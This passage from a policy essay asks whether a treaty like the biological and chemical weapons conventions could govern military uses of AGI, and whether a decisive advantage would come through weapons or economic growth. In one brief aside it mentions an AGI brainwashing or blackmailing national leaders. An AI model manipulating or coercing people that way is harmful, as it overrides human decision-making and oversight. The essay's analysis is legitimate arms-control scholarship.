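Members returned to the subject in 2022, when they set up a working group to strengthen the convention. The group also works by consensus, and CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) names Iran and Russia as the two delegations that have raised objections in recent sessions. About half of the group's draft report had formal agreement in December 2025. CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) reports that 93.5 percent had formal or informal agreement by the end of August 2026. The group had only five working days left, from 7 to 11 December. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who had presided over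 the 2022 conference, warned that the whole process might collapse without an agreement. If members don't adopt the complete text, they aren't obliged to stand by the parts they have already accepted.

Even if the talks succeed, they won't produce inspectors soon. The draft proposes a further working group on compliance and verification. CBW Events' *Some progress in clusters* (2026) reports that delegates still disagreed in August about whether any arrangements that group discussed could be legally binding. An earlier version of the draft, the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), encourages members to be more transparent voluntarily but says this is "not a substitute for verification".

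### Governments that joined and cheated

The Soviet Union was one of the three governments that formally held the biological convention's documents. Within about two years of signing, it set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that officially made vaccines and other medicines. Biopreparat did some of that work, but it also developed anthrax, plague and smallpox as weapons. The Soviet program as a whole eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

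In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and American intelligence agencies suspected a leak but couldn't prove it. Ten years later the director of a Biopreparat institute defected to Britain and described the Soviet biological weapons program. British and American teams visited several sites in 1991 and saw suspicious equipment, but their hosts gave civilian explanations for much of it. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the program had existed.

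The Soviet Union's Biopreparat is probably the best historical example of a civilian program that served as cover for a military one. The cover worked for well over a decade because much of the equipment and many of the staff could have been making medicines. An accident and a defector did more to expose the weapons program than any foreign visitor. Some of the scientists involved later said they had assumed the Americans were cheating too, although President Nixon had ended the American biological weapons program in 1969.

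Syria joined the chemical convention in 2013, a few weeks after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus. It handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals but kept some back. International investigators later held the Syrian government responsible for further attacks, including one with sarin at Khan Shaykhun in 2017 and one with chlorine at Douma in 2018. Since Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024, the OPCW has been working with the new authorities to find and destroy what remains.

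Russia finished destroying its declared chemical weapons stockpile in September 2017, and the OPCW verified the work. Less than six months later, someone put Novichok, a nerve agent of Soviet design, on a door handle in the English city of Salisbury. The OPCW confirmed the chemical's identity, and Britain blamed Russian military intelligence. The United States has since accused Russia of using chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War, against Ukrainian troops. In a press release that The St Kitts Nevis Observer printed as *International Experts Convene In London To Tackle Evolving Chemical Weapons Threats*, a British defense official spoke of Russia's "continued use" of chemical weapons. Russia denies all of these accusations.

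In July 2026 the European Union sanctioned six Russians for helping to develop chemical weapons, including epibatidine (Інше ТВ, *ЄС продовжив санкційний механізм щодо застосування хімічної зброї до 2031 року*, 2026). Epibatidine is a frog poison that chemists once studied as a possible painkiller. It isn't on the convention's schedules, so, as with chlorine, only the general purpose criterion makes it illegal as a weapon. The criterion didn't prevent anyone from developing epibatidine as a weapon, but it gives other governments a legal basis for punishing its use.

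### Why most governments have held back

Despite these failures, few countries have biological or chemical weapons today, and fewer have used them. One explanation is that governments fear retaliation in kind. In the Second World War, Germany had nerve agents and Britain and the United States had large stocks of mustard gas, but neither side used gas against the other's armies. Italy used gas in Ethiopia in the 1930s, Japan used it in China, and Iraq used it against Iran and its own Kurdish citizens in the 1980s. Most of these victims had little or no gas to retaliate with, and neither did the Syrians in Douma.

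Nixon gave up biological weapons without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. Their low military value explains this better than fear of retaliation in kind. Germs act slowly, depend on the weather and may infect the attacker's own troops, and a country with nuclear weapons hardly needs biological ones as a deterrent. Gas is also less useful against soldiers with masks and protective suits. But the Soviet leadership evidently saw enough value in biological weapons to build a huge secret program, and gas let the Syrian government reach people sheltering in cellars from shelling.

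Others credit a moral taboo. Governments that use poison gas nearly always deny it, while they often publicly defend bombing cities. The denials could reflect a fear of sanctions, but other countries impose those sanctions partly because they consider gas worse than explosives. The EU now has 31 people and six organizations on its chemical weapons sanctions list. The taboo can't explain every case of restraint, since Nazi Germany refrained from using gas on the battlefield while murdering millions of people with it in the camps.

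Verification seems to explain the least about why these weapons are rare. The biological convention has no verification, yet biological weapons have stayed rarer than chemical ones. CBW Events gives the convention a major part of the credit for this, but that claim is hard to test because most governments might never have wanted biological weapons anyway. Verification probably did more for disarmament, since the United States and Russia could each check that the other was reducing its stockpile.

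States probably gave up biological and chemical weapons mainly because they feared retaliation and the weapons had little military value. The taboo and the treaties then gave anyone still tempted to cheat more to lose. If so, the bans succeeded largely because most armies were not giving up much.

### How well the comparison fits AGI

An army that gave up AGI would lose much more than one that gave up biological weapons. It can win a war without anthrax by using other weapons, but AGI could improve nearly all of those weapons, along with planning and supply. Daley also notes that some nuclear agreements rested partly on both sides accepting that they were roughly equal and could destroy each other, while a race that might give the winner a lasting monopoly offers no such basis for restraint. The comparison with biological weapons works better for particular uses of AGI. Most governments probably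 see little advantage in letting a machine decide to launch nuclear weapons, so they might give that up as readily as they gave up biological weapons.

Defensive research is already a problem under the biological convention. In 2001 the New York Times revealed that the United States had secretly built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet, and had planned to make a strain of anthrax that might resist vaccines. American officials called this work defensive, but they might have objected if another country had done it. Limits on quantity help because defenders need only small samples, but there is no equivalent for software, which a defender can copy at almost no cost. Negotiators could instead limit how widely an army deploys a system, for example by capping the number of armed drones the system may control, although an army could raise that number quickly.

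The number of actors is more encouraging. Thousands of laboratories can grow bacteria, but only a few companies, mostly in two countries, can train a leading AI model. An agreement between those two countries would cover most of the field. That advantage shrinks once developers publish a model's weights, because any competent group can then run the model, just as any competent laboratory can grow a pathogen from a sample.

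A purpose-based treaty for AI might also lead to disputes about access, as the biological convention has. In return for giving up biological weapons, members of that convention have a right to the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment and knowledge for peaceful purposes. Some importing countries want to challenge refusals of export licenses, while exporters insist on their right to refuse. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports that this dispute was still unresolved after the August session. A country that promised to use AI only for peaceful purposes would presumably object if it couldn't buy American chips.

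Detecting violations would be the hardest task for outsiders. Sarin leaves traces in soil and blood that a laboratory can find weeks later, and tissue that Russian pathologists kept from the Sverdlovsk victims later confirmed that they had inhaled anthrax. But a missile makes the same crater whether an officer or an AI chose the target, and an investigator would need the army's own records to find out which. Biological weapons programs are hard to tell apart from peaceful work, and with AI this difficulty would extend to the attack itself.

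### What an equivalent rule would forbid

The conventions ban weapons and leave most military biology and chemistry alone. Army doctors vaccinate soldiers, and military chemists develop explosives and fuels. An equivalent rule for AGI would leave most military uses of it alone too:

| Use of a general AI system | Under a rule modeled on the conventions |
|---|---|
| Designing a nerve agent or pathogen for an attack | Already illegal if a state makes the weapon |
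| Deciding to launch nuclear weapons | Could be illegal |
| Choosing and attacking people without a human decision | Could be illegal, if states agreed on a definition |
| Studying such systems in order to defend against them | Legal, perhaps with limits on scale |
| Recommending targets to an officer | Probably legal |
| Analyzing intercepted messages or planning a campaign | Legal |
| Military logistics, medicine and paperwork | Legal |

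Banning the use of AI to make chemical or biological weapons needs no new treaty. The OPCW's text of the chemical convention covers toxic chemicals "regardless of their origin or of their method of production", and the biological convention has similar wording for toxins. A state that made a poison designed by an AI would break the law just as if a chemist had designed it. The biological convention also forbids members from helping anyone else acquire biological weapons, so a government that knowingly supplied a model for that purpose would probably be in breach. However, neither treaty forbids having a model that could design such weapons.

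Governments have made the most progress on a rule for autonomous weapons, but not much. In November 2026 the review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons ended without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. The members instead gave a group of experts two years to develop an "instrument" and recommend whether it should be binding (Anews, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty*, 2026). A month earlier, 163 states had backed a resolution in a UN General Assembly committee calling for negotiations. The Red Cross wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that behave unpredictably or directly target people, and to restrict the rest. An army that accepted those rules could still use the same AI model at its headquarters to plan the war.

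The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 is a closer precedent for a ban on all military use of AGI than the biological and chemical weapons conventions, because it reserves the continent for peaceful purposes and bans military bases, maneuvers and weapons tests there. But it allows soldiers and military equipment to support research, and few governments had much military use for Antarctica before the treaty.

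## Whether a decisive advantage from AGI would come through weapons or the economy

A treaty modeled on the biological and chemical weapons conventions would leave business and most science alone. That makes sense if AGI threatens other countries mainly through weapons. But suppose a company uses AGI only to design medicines, run factories and build better robots, and its home country's economy grows to ten times the size of any other. Other countries might then have lost much of their ability to refuse what that country wanted, even though an inspector would find no weapons work.

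The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in 2014 that an actor has a *decisive strategic advantage* if its technological and other advantages are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". This definition doesn't require weapons, and a country could be far stronger than its rivals without meeting it. A rule that kept AGI civilian would do a good deal to prevent such an advantage if it came through weapons, but much less if it came through economic growth and science.

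### The case for a military breakthrough

In "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner predicts that superintelligence will give its owner both a decisive economic lead and a decisive military one. His main illustration is the Gulf War of 1991, when an American-led coalition routed a large Iraqi army with technology perhaps 20 or 30 years ahead. He thinks superintelligence could compress a century of military research into a few years, which would open a much wider gap.

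The leading country might then cripple an enemy's forces with cyberattacks and swarms of small drones. Aschenbrenner thinks it might even defeat nuclear deterrence, because better sensors could find hidden submarines and missile launchers. *Summary of Situational Awareness* says these weapons would come from faster progress in every field of science and technology. Even his military forecast therefore depends partly on research that civilians could do.

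The Gulf War shows what a technological lead can do to a conventional army, but it is weak evidence about what such a lead could do to Russia or China, because they have nuclear weapons and Iraq had none.

### Why nuclear deterrence is hard to defeat

James Fearon, a political scientist, makes the opposing case in his chapter in Kreps and colleagues. Until nuclear weapons existed, an attacker usually had to defeat an army before it could destroy the cities behind it. A nuclear-armed state can destroy an enemy's cities even while losing on the battlefield. North Korea has about 2 percent of China's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade.

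To undo this, AGI would have to enable either a first strike that destroyed all of an enemy's usable nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defense against them. Fearon thinks both are unlikely, even if AGI includes superintelligence.

A disarming strike would have to eliminate submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried warheads at about the same time. Thousands of sensors, missiles and people would have to perform as planned. Suppose, for illustration, that the attack needs 1,000 independent steps and each works 99.9 percent of the time. The chance that all of them work is about 37 percent. The attacker could add backups to improve the odds, but it couldn't rehearse the whole attack against the real target. Fearon doubts that even an AGI could reliably estimate the chance of success.

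The defender can also keep making its weapons harder to find, for example by building decoys or moving its launchers at random. Fearon cites work by Edward Geist, who argues that finding every weapon by combining data from many sensors may be impossible for any computer. If new sensors made submarines easy to find in the oceans, countries could move their missile submarines to Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or Qinghai Lake, where an enemy's antisubmarine forces could not follow.

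A perfect missile defense also wouldn't stop bombs delivered by other means. Russia's worries about American missile defenses seem to have contributed to its work on Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo. A frightened government could also hide small bombs in an enemy country in advance, much as smugglers bring in drugs.

Fearon argues convincingly that AGI would not quickly leave nuclear powers defenseless. But many of his countermeasures take time. A government can't move its submarines to a lake in a few weeks, and Fearon accepts that AGI could weaken today's nuclear forces until governments adapt. He also has no answer to an AGI that could brainwash or blackmail a country's leaders, though he considers this fanciful.

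Most countries don't have nuclear weapons, so Fearon's argument applies to them only if a nuclear-armed ally would fight for them. A country with AGI might therefore gain overwhelming military power over much of the world without meeting Bostrom's definition.

### The limits of cleverness and speed

Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, doubts that AGI would make even a conventional army unbeatable. Armies avoid being predictable, so the best strategist can still lose. When Germany conquered France in 1940, its plan depended on the French and British failing to notice the main attack in time. If they had reacted sooner, they might have surrounded the attacking army. An AGI might have chosen the plan with the best odds, but that plan could still have failed.

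Speed also has limits. In Ukraine, each side has countered the other's drones with jammers and nets. An army fighting with AGI-controlled machines would lose many and have to keep replacing them, so its factories' output would limit what it could do. Weisiger expects the gains to be largest against armies that are already badly prepared for modern war.

Weisiger makes a similar argument about hacking. Russia has had every reason to use its best cyber weapons against Ukraine, yet it has not disabled Ukrainian society. He wrote this in November 2025, before tests of Mythos Preview and Astra showed how fast AI was improving at cyberattacks, so the record of human hackers may be a poor guide to what AI could do. He also relies heavily on "air gaps", which keep critical computers off outside networks. They help, but the Stuxnet program sabotaged Iranian centrifuges that were not connected to the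 internet.

A country that won every battle could still struggle to govern the people it defeated. The United States had ample military power in Afghanistan and Iraq but could not impose the governments it wanted. Complete world domination would require solving that problem almost everywhere.

Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, puts the chance of AGI by 2041 at about zero. By AGI he means a single system that exceeds people in every area, a stricter definition than most. He thinks machines can't supply the goals and values that guide decisions in war. But the leaders of a country with AGI could supply those themselves, so his argument works better against replacing generals with AI than against giving them AI to use.

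Lindsay is more persuasive about motives. AI companies and defense contractors can both profit from stories about decisive weapons. Aschenbrenner has a financial interest too, since he founded an AI investment fund that, according to Aalborg University, manages more than $1.5 billion. That is a reason to want evidence from people who have less to gain, though it doesn't make his forecast wrong.

### Outgrowing everyone else

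Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, explores how a country could gain a decisive strategic advantage without attacking anyone or breaking international norms. Davidson calls the piece speculative and sets aside the possibility that other countries would use force to stop the leading country.

If two economies grow at the same steady rate, the larger one always stays the same number of times larger. AGI could change this by letting a country turn output into more labor. Factories run by AI could build robots, which could build more factories and more robots. The growth rate would then rise as the economy got larger. Davidson illustrates this with the following equation:

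*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*)

Here *Y*₀ is a country's output at the start, *t* is time, and *k* determines how strongly size increases growth. At any moment the economy grows at the rate *kY*, so an economy that is twice as large grows twice as fast.

Suppose one group of countries starts with 60 percent of world output and initially grows by 6 percent a year, while the rest start with 40 percent and initially grow by 4 percent. Under the equation, the leading group's output is 2.25 times the other's after ten years, six times after 15, and about 50 times after sixteen and a half. Two months later, the leading group's output becomes infinite. This is impossible in a real economy, so the equation must stop applying at some point, and the size of the lead depends on how far growth gets before then.

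Trade makes it harder for a single country to pull ahead, because the others can combine their economies. Davidson concludes that the leader would need more than half of world output to outgrow them, and the United States has about a quarter. He notes that Britain's share grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution and estimates that a similar change could bring the American share to about 70 percent. (An eightfold rise in a 25 percent share is impossible, so he presumably multiplied the ratio of American to foreign output.)

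Davidson is least sure about a further objection, that others can copy the leader. A follower can take apart a robot, hire people who understand it, or train a model on the answers of the leader's AI. American companies would also want to sell AI services abroad. For example, a German factory could use an American model to build robots that would then be in Germany. To keep its lead, the American government would have to block many profitable sales. Davidson thinks this would take a large, coordinated effort, most likely by the United States and its allies against authoritarian countries.

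*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) models two competing blocs that differ in AI quality, deployment and hardware to examine when a lead grows and when it fades. Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times under widely varying assumptions. In about a fifth of the runs, economic forces tended to close the gap between the blocs. In about half, the leader's income reached at least 100 times the follower's within 20 years, which requires the leader's income to grow about 26 percentage points faster each year.

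These shares aren't probabilities, because Sytsma drew his assumptions evenly from ranges that he often had little evidence for. The differences between runs are more informative. AI kept improving itself in 96 percent of the runs with a hundredfold gap. In nearly all the others, the leader reached that gap by spending its extra income on more hardware.

Sytsma also tested what happened if the follower waited until the leader was five times as rich before trying to restrict the leader's chips, supplies and expansion. A medium-strength effort prevented the hundredfold gap in only 6 percent of the runs with self-improving AI, compared with 67.5 percent of the runs without it. Waiting is therefore risky if AI can improve itself. But the model leaves out alliances and noneconomic competition, and it assumes that AGI can replace human labor perfectly and that its owners keep control of it.

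In principle, even one company might come to own more than the rest of the world combined. In a calculation by Forethought, a company with a monopoly on the best AI starts with $1 trillion of machines and buildings. If it doubled them every month for nine months, it would have $512 trillion, more than the roughly $400 trillion owned by everyone else. Davidson thinks this is unlikely, partly because the government would have strong security reasons to step in. It would have those reasons even if the company made no weapons.

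### How electricity changed armies

The history of electricity suggests a slower process. In *Engines of Power*, Ding and Dafoe (2021) argue that general-purpose technologies change armies in many small ways over decades, partly by making the whole economy more productive. Industrial generators appeared in the 1870s, but American factories did not get the full benefit until the 1920s, after they had changed their layouts and given each machine its own motor.

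Armed forces were also slow to adopt new technology. The US Navy could have used radio in 1899 but took about 15 years to adopt it fully, partly because captains saw it as a threat to their authority at sea. Radar, one of electricity's most important military uses, didn't play a major role until the 1940s.

Electricity affected war mainly through communication, detection and production. Britain had 154 military aircraft in 1914, and four years later its factories were making 30,000 a year. Many people had expected something more dramatic. In 1911 a magazine imagined waves of electricity that would destroy everything for hundreds of miles. In the 1930s Britain's Air Ministry asked the physicist Robert Watson-Watt about a German "death ray". He thought one unlikely and said that using radio to detect things was more promising. His suggestion led to British radar.

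Some scholars expect general-purpose technologies to spread quickly and narrow the gap between strong and weak armies. Ding and Dafoe instead expect them to favor countries with a strong civilian industry in the technology. Russia, for example, pioneered radio jamming in 1904 but had a weak electrical industry. At Tannenberg in 1914, its army lacked equipment and people trained to encrypt messages, so the Germans could read its marching orders. They took about 100,000 Russians prisoner.

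On this view, a rule that kept AGI out of weapons laboratories would not affect most of what determines military power. But electricity is also evidence against a sudden, decisive lead, because several countries electrified at about the same time and none came to dominate the rest. AGI could spread faster than electricity because it could itself help redesign the factories and train the staff. One historical case can't show how much faster, and naval captains may be just as slow to give up authority to software.

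### Ten years of unequal growth

*Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (Davidson, 2021) contrasts the world's growth of about 3 percent a year since 1900 with "explosive" growth of 30 percent a year. If two countries start with equal economies, and one grows by 30 percent a year while the other grows by 3 percent, the first economy will be (1.30 / 1.03)*ᵗ* times the size of the second after *t* years. That is about 2 times the size after three years, 3.2 times after five, and slightly more than 10 times after ten.

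Small changes in the assumptions matter a lot. If the follower copied enough technology to grow by 15 percent a year, the tenfold gap would take almost 19 years to open. In another model from RAND, AI agents might add 3.8 percentage points to growth. If only the leader got that boost, growing by 6.8 percent a year while the follower grew by 3 percent, a tenfold lead would take more than 60 years. Forethought acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth greatly.

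Ten years is a short time for an economy to pull ahead, but it would give a nuclear-armed rival that can see what is happening time to respond. The rival could copy the technology, join a trading bloc with other worried countries, and build more missiles and decoys. Even at the end of the decade, it could match the leader's military budget by spending 20 percent of its output while the leader spent 2 percent. It might also use force to stop the leader's growth if it believed it was about to lose everything. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* accepts that a small country with a long head start could outgrow everyone, but only if nobody attacks it or imposes a very strong blockade.

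A country falling behind economically would find it hard to decide when to use force. Fearon compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. A government can plausibly threaten to take that risk to defend its territory. It would have trouble making the same threat because another country's economy was growing too fast, especially if some of its own citizens were buying that country's medicines. The leading country could therefore become very rich without ever giving its rival a clear reason to fight.

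That wealth might still not be enough to defeat the rival's nuclear forces. A leader with ten times the output can spend ten times as much on defense, but the rival can keep up if it can add a missile or decoy for less than a tenth of what the leader must spend to stop it. Fearon expects the nuclear-armed side to retain cheap options, so he thinks even enormous growth would not allow the leader to invade. The example of North Korea supports his view, since vastly richer countries have failed to make it give up its weapons. It also shows that a nuclear-armed country can remain very poor.

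### Where a civilian rule could act

No one can coerce others with wealth or science without using them to threaten, take or withhold something. For military coercion, this means building arms or, as Dumbacher (2025) notes in *The Path of Most Resistance*, connecting AGI to hardware or infrastructure. Fearon thinks AGI's most important military effect may be a more efficient arms industry.

A civilian rule could apply at this point by forbidding an AGI program to design weapons and requiring a legislative vote before its factories made them. The rule would also have to cover the program's customers, or an arms maker could buy its robots and use them to build interceptors. Even then, a government could abandon the rule in a war. During the First World War, many leading American electrical manufacturers reported that 90 to 95 percent of their plants were supporting government needs, although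 most of that industry had grown by serving civilians.

A country that relies on economic pressure doesn't have to convert civilian AGI to military use. If it makes the only affordable robots or the best medicines, it can threaten to stop selling them. Neither a rule against weapons work nor a sincere civilian charter would prevent this.

Sharing the technology would reduce the danger of economic domination but might increase the danger of military domination. Davidson thinks a bloc that tried to outgrow its rivals would probably do so by extending the existing export controls on AI chips. If the United States instead sold the chips or the weights freely, the economic gap would narrow, but a rival's army would get the same general system.

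A government could instead sell access to a model while keeping the weights, as Forethought proposes for its international project. Other countries could then use AGI in their hospitals and factories, and the seller could refuse to serve their armies. But the seller could also cut off the hospitals and factories, and that threat would grow as those countries came to depend on the model.
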